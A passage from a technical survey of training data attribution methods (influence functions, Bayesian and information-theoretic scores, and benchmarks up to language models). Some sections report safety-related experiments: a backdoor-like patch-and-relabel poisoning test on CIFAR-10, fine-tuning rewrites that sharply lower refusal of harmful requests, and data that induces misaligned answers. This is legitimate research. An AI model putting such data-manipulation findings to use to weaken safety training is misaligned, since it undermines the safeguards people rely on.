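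change in f(xᵢ) ≈ eᵢvᵢ, with vᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ)·H⁻¹∇f(xᵢ).

If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix H⁻¹, and we treat the network as linear for small parameter changes, then vᵢ is the variance of the output at xᵢ. The variance is low where many similar training examples determine the output, and high where there are few. A mislabelled photograph surrounded by thousands of similar ones can therefore have a large error but little effect.

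We multiply by p(1 − p) to get the change in the predicted probability. The choice of scale matters. To show this, we fit the four points −4, −1, 1 and 3 with the logistic loss, C = 1 and no constant b, as before. The table gives absolute values.

| Example | Error | Variance | Change in own score: estimate | Change in own score: refitted | Change in own probability: estimate | Change in own probability: refitted |
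|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.028 | 6.7 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 3.8 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The example at 3 has the largest effect on its own score, because the variance grows with the square of the distance from 0. On the probability scale, the examples at −1 and 1 have the largest effects on their own predictions. These two examples are also the support vectors of the hinge-loss machine.

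For that machine, we can find them without the variance, because the loss alone gives zero weight to the examples at −4 and 3, however uncertain the model is about them. With cross-entropy, ranking examples by error times variance gives no such natural cutoff.

In this framework too, the hinge loss can have a nonzero slope where its slope is normally zero. Nickl and colleagues handle losses with kinks by averaging the loss over the posterior before taking the derivative. For the hinge loss in a linear model, the averaged downward slope is the probability that the example's m is below 1. An example whose m averages 1 has a slope of ½, so this method assigns influence to examples on the margin, which ordinary influence functions do not. If m averages 3 with a standard deviation of ½, the slope is about 0.00003 instead of zero.

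Nickl and colleagues expect a few examples to account for most of a model's sensitivity, since the equation is a sum in which the largest natural gradients count most. They liken this to the representer theorem and support vectors. The argument is weak, because a sum can also have 50,000 terms of similar size, and the representer theorem doesn't make any weights zero. Only experiments can show how concentrated the sensitivity is.

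The product eᵢvᵢ also isn't an attribution for a particular query. For a query x, we have to replace the variance by a covariance, which gives

change in f(x) ≈ eᵢ∇f(x)·H⁻¹∇f(xᵢ).

In the four-point example, removing 3 lowers its own score by 0.30 but the score at 0.5 by only 0.05. The covariance can't exceed √(vᵢvₓ) in size, where vₓ is the variance at the query, so an example with a small enough error and variance has a small estimated effect on every query. But we can't tell from a large self-effect which queries depend on the example.

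### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Nickl and colleagues tested the estimates on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with a different network for each. They removed randomly chosen training examples one at a time, 1,000 from each of the first two datasets and 100 from CIFAR-10. After each removal they continued training and compared the change in the network's prediction for the removed example with the estimate, which they calculated using a K-FAC approximation of the Hessian.

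The estimates correlated well with the actual changes and roughly preserved their ranking. Most examples had extremely small effects, and a small fraction had large ones. The images with large effects were often ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. Adding up the individual estimates also predicted the changes well for groups of 16 or 64 digits.

This test is easier than the ones in which influence functions failed. Training continued from the original network's parameters, which keeps the new network close to the old one. The query was always the removed image, whose prediction usually changes far more than the prediction for any other image. The networks were also small, with at most 895,000 parameters.

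Nickl and colleagues tracked the estimates during training for networks on all three datasets, including a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and found that a shrinking fraction of the examples accounted for the high sensitivities. We would expect this, because the errors on easy examples shrink as the network fits them. But the researchers didn't test whether training on the sensitive examples alone gives the same model.

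### Predicting the test loss during training

We can use the same product to estimate the leave-one-out loss without retraining. We add eᵢvᵢ to each training example's output, compute the loss at the new output, and sum the losses over the examples. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.2. With an error of −0.1 and a variance of 10, the estimated score without the example is 1.2 and the probability is 0.77, so the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.26.

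For the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this estimate followed a curve similar to that of the test loss throughout training. In separate experiments with other networks, it matched the test loss almost perfectly across different strengths of the parameter penalty. The average over all examples can be right even if many of the individual estimates are wrong, so these results support using the estimates to predict generalization more than they support using them for attribution.

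The quality of the estimate depends on how we approximate the posterior. During training, iBLR, an optimizer that learns a variance for each parameter, gave the best results. The estimate didn't work well with ordinary gradient descent and a diagonal approximation to the Hessian. K-FAC improved the estimate, but it was still worse than iBLR's and deteriorated when the network overfitted. With Adam, small batches gave better estimates than larger ones.

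The size of iBLR's variances depends on an initial value for the curvature. Nickl and colleagues chose this value from four candidates so that the estimates predicted the test loss well, and the close match in level is therefore partly due to that choice.

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, improved the optimizer so that it learns the variances with almost the same computation as Adam, and used it to train language models of up to 773 million parameters. They report that it also predicts generalization and estimates sensitivity to data accurately.

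### A few remembered examples

Older work by some of the same researchers uses important examples to preserve what a network has learned. A network trained on one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, keep a few examples from each task and penalize changes in the network's outputs on them.

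The rule selects the examples with the largest second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For two classes, this derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The selected images are close to the decision boundary and hard to classify. In the four-point example, the rule selects the points −1 and 1, as the support vector machine does.

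Pan and colleagues' rule needs only one pass through the network and doesn't use the label. If a network assigns 99% probability to "dog" for an image labelled "cat", the error is 0.99 but p(1 − p) is only about 0.01. Their rule therefore ranks the image low, while error times variance can rank it highly. This suits their purpose, which is to preserve the network's behaviour rather than find the examples that changed it.

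Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, use remembered examples to update a model after its training data change. To remove example k, they minimize

−ℓₖ(w) + Σᵢ ℓ(old prediction on i, new prediction on i) + (δ/2)‖w − w_old‖²,

where i runs over the remembered examples and δ is the strength of the original penalty on w. The old model's predictions replace the labels, as in the proximal problem of Bae and colleagues. For a linear model on fixed features that remembers every training input, the solution is exactly the retrained model. This works because the gradient of the original objective is zero at w_old, so replacing the labels by the old predictions and centring the penalty on w_old leaves the gradient unchanged everywhere.

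With fewer remembered examples, the error comes only from forgotten examples whose predictions would change. On two small datasets, with logistic regression and a small neural network, remembering 2–5% of the data was usually enough to match the accuracy of full retraining. Training on the same few examples with their true labels did much worse. On CIFAR-10, remembering half of the past data still left a gap to full retraining, though further tuning improved the results.

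These sets resemble support vectors, and Khan and Swaroop show that their method is equivalent to known ways of adding and removing data in support vector machines. But the remembered examples aren't enough to rebuild the model, because the method also requires the old parameters and predictions. In a neural network, the method isn't exact even with every example in memory, since the features change with the parameters.

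### Influence as a covariance

We can also compute influence directly from a posterior, without inverting a Hessian. If we give an example slightly more weight in the training loss, the posterior average of any quantity changes at a rate of minus its covariance with the example's loss. For a query's loss,

influence of i = −Cov(ℓᵢ, query loss).

In the fit to 0, 0 and 3, the posterior for the constant c has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3. The covariance of c with the loss ½(c − 3)² is −2/3, so the number 3 has an influence of 2/3 on c, as in the classical formula.

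*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples parameters by taking noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps them near their trained values. The method records the loss on every training example and query at each sample, then computes the covariances between training and query losses. It works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC covers only certain types of layers. When the Hessian is invertible, the classical influence is the leading term of the covariance.

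The method can score individual words as easily as whole texts, because one run through the network gives the loss on every word. In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle" rose and fell together, as did those on "3" and "three". For a small number of queries, the method takes less computation than EK-FAC. However, sampling accurately from a neural network's posterior is difficult. The posterior also depends on the strength of the penalty and the amount of noise. Kreer and colleagues have no rigorous way to choose these settings, although their results were stable over a wide range of them.

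### Information lost with a set of examples

In April 2026, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, proposed dropping the error from the product and scoring sets of examples by uncertainty alone. The information loss of a set is the increase in the entropy of the query's output when we withhold the set. For a bell curve, this is

½ ln(variance without the set / variance with all the data).

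In the earlier regression with examples A, D and the identical pair B and C, the variance of w is one divided by the sum of the squared inputs, or 1/10. The score is the same for every query.

| Removed | Fall in w | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Removing B and C together loses more than twice as much information as removing B alone, so the score accounts for the redundancy that additive estimates miss. The score also selects the pair whose removal flips the sign of w, but it would select the same pair whatever the labels were. If all four examples lay exactly on a line through 0, removing B and C would lose just as much information without changing w.

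For a neural network, Tailor and colleagues treat the gradients as the features of a linear regression, compress them as TRAK does, and build each set greedily, one example at a time. A cheaper version scores a set by its information gain, the reduction in entropy when we train on that set alone. The greedy search for this version finds a set with at least 63% of the largest possible gain. When the assumed noise variance σ² is large, both scores approach

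Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x)²/(2σ²K(x, x)),

where K is the gradient kernel. In this limit the score is again a plain sum over examples, so it no longer accounts for duplicates. The square also means that it doesn't distinguish examples that raise the output from those that lower it.

In one test, Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to the next class. For a test image with the pattern, a method should retrieve the 50 altered training images from the same original class. The table shows what share of each method's top 50 images are from this group.

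| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Information gain | 97.4% |
| Similarity of last-layer features | 98.5% |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 5.8% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

EK-FAC and TRAK probably had low scores because the network had learned the altered images almost perfectly. The errors on those images were close to zero, so any score that multiplies by the error was also close to zero. But simple similarity did about as well as the information scores, so the test doesn't show that entropy is necessary.

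When Tailor and colleagues removed the images each method selected and retrained the model, more predictions flipped with the information scores than with the other methods on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, TRAK came very close to the information scores. For a language model on a text task, influence functions did better when few examples were removed. All methods could choose only from examples with the query's label, which helps a score that ignores labels.

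The two information scores differed most when the goal was to choose a small training set. With 1% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% test accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for those chosen by influence functions. Information loss did markedly worse than information gain. It selects the set whose removal does the most damage, which may contain many near-copies, and these add little when a small set has to replace the whole training data.

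## How the definitions compare in tests, up to language models

Attribution methods rank very differently on different tests, as they did in the experiments of Tailor and colleagues. Every common test is based on a particular definition of "depends on", and a method can do well simply because it uses the same definition.

### Agreement with retraining

The linear datamodeling score compares an attribution method's predictions with the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the training data. This favours methods that estimate the effect of removing examples, especially datamodels, so a weighted sum that decomposes a prediction exactly can still get a low score.

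Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much chance variation between training runs lowers the score. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between the average outputs of different subsets. If we average R runs per subset, the measured correlation is

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

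For a typical query, λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. We can use these values to calculate the highest correlation a perfect method could reach.

| Runs per subset | CIFAR-10 | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For a given query the factor is the same for every method, so it hardly affects their ranking. But it makes scores hard to compare across datasets, or across papers with different numbers of runs. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

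Using few subsets also lowers the score. With four subsets, a true rank correlation of 0.3 is measured as about 0.24 on average. With a correction for this bias, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without the correction. Averaging a method's own scores over several networks raises the result, so a fair comparison uses the same number of networks for every method.

### Tests that don't measure removal effects

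Most other tests rely on an expectation of what a good list of examples looks like. The same-class check takes the five training examples with the highest scores and counts how many belong to the class that the network predicted. Exact removal effects can fail this check. In the four-point support vector machine, the query 2 has a score of 2. Deleting the positive example at 1 lowers the score by 1.5, and deleting the negative example at −1 lowers it by 0.6. Deleting either of the others changes nothing. The negative example at −1 therefore ranks second, but the check would count it as a mistake.

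Last-layer sums such as DualDA's pass this test almost automatically. A training image gets a positive weight only for its own class, and if the features are outputs of the nonlinearity max(0, z), no similarity is negative, so only images of the predicted class can have positive scores.

For the same-subclass check, researchers merge pairs of dissimilar classes, train a network on the merged labels, and see whether the top-ranked examples come from the query's original class. The check favours methods that select examples with similar features and penalizes methods that select examples near the boundary, since those may come from either half of the merged class.

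Garima and colleagues tested how well TracIn finds wrong labels by ranking the training examples according to each one's score on itself. This test favours scores that grow with the model's error, such as error times uncertainty.

Shortcut tests add a mark, such as a frame, to some training images of one class. The network learns to associate the mark with the class and then misclassifies marked test images from other classes. A method does well if it ranks the marked training images above the rest. But the marked images are interchangeable, so removing any one of them barely changes the prediction, and a method that correctly reports these small effects can do badly. The test favours methods that measure similarity or score whole sets of images.

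Finally, researchers retrain on only the top-ranked examples, or on everything except them. They usually rank examples by average importance over many queries, so these tests don't check which examples an individual prediction depends on. Retraining on only the top-ranked examples favours varied sets that can replace the full data, as in sample compression, while retraining without them favours examples that no others can replace.

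### Nine methods on three image datasets

Yolcu and colleagues ran all seven tests on DualDA and eight other methods. The others were representer points, TRAK, TracIn, two direct comparisons of gradients, and three approximations of influence functions (LiSSA, EK-FAC and Arnoldi). They used each method to score the training set for 2,000 test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and animal photographs.

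DualDA had the fourth-best average rank over the tests on digits, the second-best on CIFAR-10 and the best on the animals. It was the fastest method on all three. Including preparation, it was between 175 and 520 times as fast as the quickest version of influence functions. After preparation, it took at most 4 milliseconds per test image, while LiSSA took 35 minutes per animal photograph, or almost seven weeks for all 2,000.

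DualDA is clearly faster, but its ranks need careful interpretation. The researchers report nine scores per dataset, counting each of the two retraining tests (on the top examples and without them) in two ways. DualDA was in the top three on 23 of the 27 scores, but with the best setting of C chosen separately for each score, which someone attributing a real prediction can't do. The other methods also ran in versions that take less compute, with TRAK using a single network instead of several and LiSSA using only the last layer.

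A higher C gives DualDA fewer support vectors. The next table shows what happened to each score as DualDA became sparser.

| Test | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | No change | No change | No change |
| Same subclass | Worse | No change | Worse |
| Wrong labels | No change | No change | Better |
| Shortcuts | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Linear datamodeling score | Better | Worse | Worse |
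| Training on the top examples | Better | Better | Better |
| Training without the top examples | Worse | Worse | Better |

The losses on subclasses and shortcuts are what we would expect from a short list. On digits, DualDA failed the shortcut test at the three standard settings of C, but passed it perfectly at C = 10⁻⁹, where far more images had nonzero weights. A list of boundary examples leaves out most of the marked images because a few are enough to determine the boundary.

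Sparsity helped most when the goal was to choose a small training set. A network trained on the top 10% of CIFAR-10 images reached 57% accuracy at C = 10 but only 23% at C = 10⁻⁹. LiSSA's selection gave 69% and TRAK's gave 38%. Networks trained on 90% of the images reached about 81%, so even a good selection of 10% loses a lot of accuracy. On digits, the test barely separates the methods because almost any 10% of the images gives about 98%.

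The apparent gain from sparsity for the animals, in the last row of the table, is probably an artefact. At C = 10, networks trained on the lowest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the photographs reached accuracies of 12%, 37%, 62% and 84%. Accuracy rose almost in proportion to the share of images kept, which suggests that whole classes were missing from the training sets. This could easily happen if most images score exactly zero and the software leaves ties in dataset order, class by class. LiSSA's ranking shows a similar pattern, with 51% accuracy from its top half and 48% from its bottom half. For EK-FAC the figures were 93% and 92%.

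### Many small influences in language models

Finding the training examples that a prediction depends on is harder for language models, because thousands of documents may contain the same fact or phrase and nobody can retrain a large model for each query. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* gave the first detailed picture of how influence is spread over a language model's training text. It used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of training sequences of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

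They found that the influences are heavy-tailed, with a few sequences scoring far higher than the rest. For most queries, the top scores follow a power law. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Although this influence is concentrated, the top 1% in a scan of 10 million sequences is still 100,000 sequences.

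The individual influences were also small. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training set would multiply the probability of the model's completion by e, or about 2.7. For the eight queries the researchers plotted, no sequence had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Raising the log-probability of a completion by 20 would take at least 200 sequences if none contributed more than 0.1 and their effects added up. The researchers concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many examples together.

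The kind of text that ranked highest changed with the size of the model. One query was a question to an AI assistant about trading harmlessness for helpfulness, together with an answer containing the phrase "a race to the bottom". The top sequence for the smallest model had little in common with the query besides that phrase, while the top sequence for the largest model discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives.

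These figures describe estimates that the researchers checked against the proximal problem of Bae and colleagues rather than by retraining, which would have required too much computation. Influence could be spread differently under another definition.

### Redundant documents and word overlap

Yu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark in which the right documents are known (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). They fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Only the documents about that function could have taught the model the answer. They varied how many documents stated each fact. If N documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

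On this task, raising N from 1 to 50 lowered TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall for the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries lowered EK-FAC's recall and brought TRAK's to nearly zero.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the way methods score a document. The evidence for a fact sits in a few tokens, but the standard score averages over all of them. The cross-entropy loss makes this worse, because its gradient at a token is

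(1 − p) × the gradient of the negative log-odds,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. More documents about a fact probably make the model more certain of exactly the tokens that state it, so their gradients nearly vanish.

Low recall also results partly from how the benchmark defines a correct document. It counts all 50 documents about a fact as correct, although removing any one of them has a tiny effect because the other 49 remain. Small errors in the approximation are then enough to rank them below irrelevant documents.

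To fix this, the researchers change the loss to drop the factor 1 − p and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens, although the resulting score is no longer an estimate of influence. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a plain comparison of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Selecting tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

It still did better in a removal test on an existing benchmark of real facts, in which the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. With the most documents deleted, changing the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This makes sense for redundant documents, because the model's error on one of them is small while the others are in the training set and would grow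 if they were all deleted. Leaving out the error therefore suits deleting groups of documents better than deleting single ones.

Much simpler methods can also do well. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It had high recall throughout the benchmark because each invented function has a name that appears nowhere else. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes word overlap an easy shortcut and call for datasets where this shortcut doesn't work.

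*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares BM25 with other methods on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on literature from Project Gutenberg. The paper's own method, DABGO, adjusts the model slightly to raise and lower the probability of a generated text and looks for the training samples whose loss changes most. To test a method, the researchers train the model for one step on the method's top-ranked samples and measure the percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

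| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Text embeddings | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

For a factual sentence, the single passage with the most similar wording had a larger effect than a step on 20 passages. For literary style, DABGO's scores kept growing as the lists got longer, which suggests that style comes from many samples.

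However, the test favors DABGO. To first order, a step on the query changes a training sample's loss by the inner product of their gradients, which is also how much a step on the sample changes the query's loss. Apart from a rescaling of the gradients, DABGO therefore measures nearly the same quantity that the test uses to score it. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the top 20 to 100 samples, and removing the samples DABGO chose again had the largest effect. This is better evidence, though it covers only four generated sentences.

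### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates on behaviours of fine-tuned language models. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence on a behaviour and the 2.5% with the lowest. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses.

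The main behaviour tested was declining to answer questions that have no known answer. In four models with one to seven billion parameters, deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the same examples had strong effects in both directions, larger than those of rewriting random examples. The next table gives safety scores from a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests. The scores come from HarmBench, a test of such requests, on which the unmodified model scored 0.841.

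| Change | Highest influence | Lowest influence | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the highest-influence examples should have raised the score, and doubling the weight of the lowest-influence examples should have lowered it. The opposite happened in both cases, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

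Luo and colleagues conclude that influence identifies good examples to change even when reweighting them has little effect. That is plausible, but rewriting adds new information to the training set, so its effect doesn't show that the model's behaviour depended on the original responses. The choice of examples also didn't always matter much. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting responses to comply reduced the score from 0.792 to 0.334 when applied to the most influential examples and to 0.346 when applied to random ones.

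Rosser and Lee reported an even more negative result for deletion in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a partly trained seven-billion-parameter model on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of documents that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. For almost every behaviour except refusal, removing these documents worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% didn't make the model use the phrase less.

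The methods were useful in some cases. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model trained on them misbehave on unrelated questions. They then used each method to remove half the mixture.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
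| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

The two experiments probably differ because the behaviours had different sources. Here, the risky examples were the only source. In the other experiment, most of the seven behaviours also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone; the exception was refusal, which didn't increase. This suggests that the model had learned most of the behaviours earlier and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If earlier training taught a behaviour, no ranking of the fine-tuning documents can find its source.

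*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should instead be judged by how well it guides decisions about what to train on. The paper also points out that the examples that have influenced a model most need not be the best ones to train it on next. For instance, a model may have learned a fact from a repeated document but would learn nothing from another copy. An attribution method's success at choosing new data is therefore weak evidence that it correctly identifies which old data a prediction depends on.

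### Attribution to concepts

A single output can be a poor stand-in for a behaviour. If we ask why a model gave one violent answer, influence functions may return training texts that share its legal vocabulary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output by a concept, represented as a direction v in the space of a layer's activations. The direction for "evil", for example, separates the activations of malicious responses from those of ordinary ones. If a(x) is the list of activations on a query x, the influence of training example i on the concept is

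−∇(v·a(x))·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

which is the usual influence formula with v·a(x) as the output.

The method takes as long as ordinary influence functions, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare H. A rough approximation takes less than a minute. It leaves out H and the parameter gradients, and scores each training example by how strongly its activations point along v. This score measures similarity and doesn't estimate the effect of training on the example.

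Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful data, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Choosing the examples by concept influence reduced the unwanted trait more than choosing them by ordinary influence functions. The fast approximation was competitive when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed when the training data were faulty solutions to math problems. Models trained on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples were often more malicious than models trained on the whole mixture.

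Another test used a real set of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on the full set raised a score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and a score for malice from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the fast approximation rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, but a malice score of 0.8. Most of the conversations were therefore redundant for improving the instruction-following score. A concept score can thus help in choosing data, but it explains a tendency that many outputs share, not why the model gave a particular answer.

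### How short a list can be

If every prediction had a short list of responsible examples, good attribution methods should roughly agree on it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and varied with the task.

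Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different methods can still work equally well in applications because they agree on which of two documents matters more. To measure this agreement, they predict one method's choice between two documents from the difference in the other method's scores, using a classifier with a single coefficient and no constant. Its accuracy is close to (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The measure therefore adds little to the rank correlation, and even a weak correlation of 0.3 gives an accuracy of about 65%.

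Low agreement between methods doesn't by itself prove that influence is spread out, since some of the methods may be wrong. The experiments with known sources and with retraining are better evidence, and they suggest that the number of training examples a prediction depends on varies with the prediction. If only one document states a fact, a prediction of that fact can depend on that document alone. EK-FAC ranked that document first for about 70% of the queries in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. Feldman and Zhang found test images whose correct classification depended largely on one training image.

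If 50 documents state the fact, a list of five can be entirely correct, but the model could still learn the fact from the other 45 if we deleted those five. We have to delete all 50 to find out whether the prediction depends on them. For habits such as formatting and tone, Rosser and Lee removed as many as 6,000 of 25,000 documents and mostly did no better than chance, so a list of ten fine-tuning examples would explain very little.
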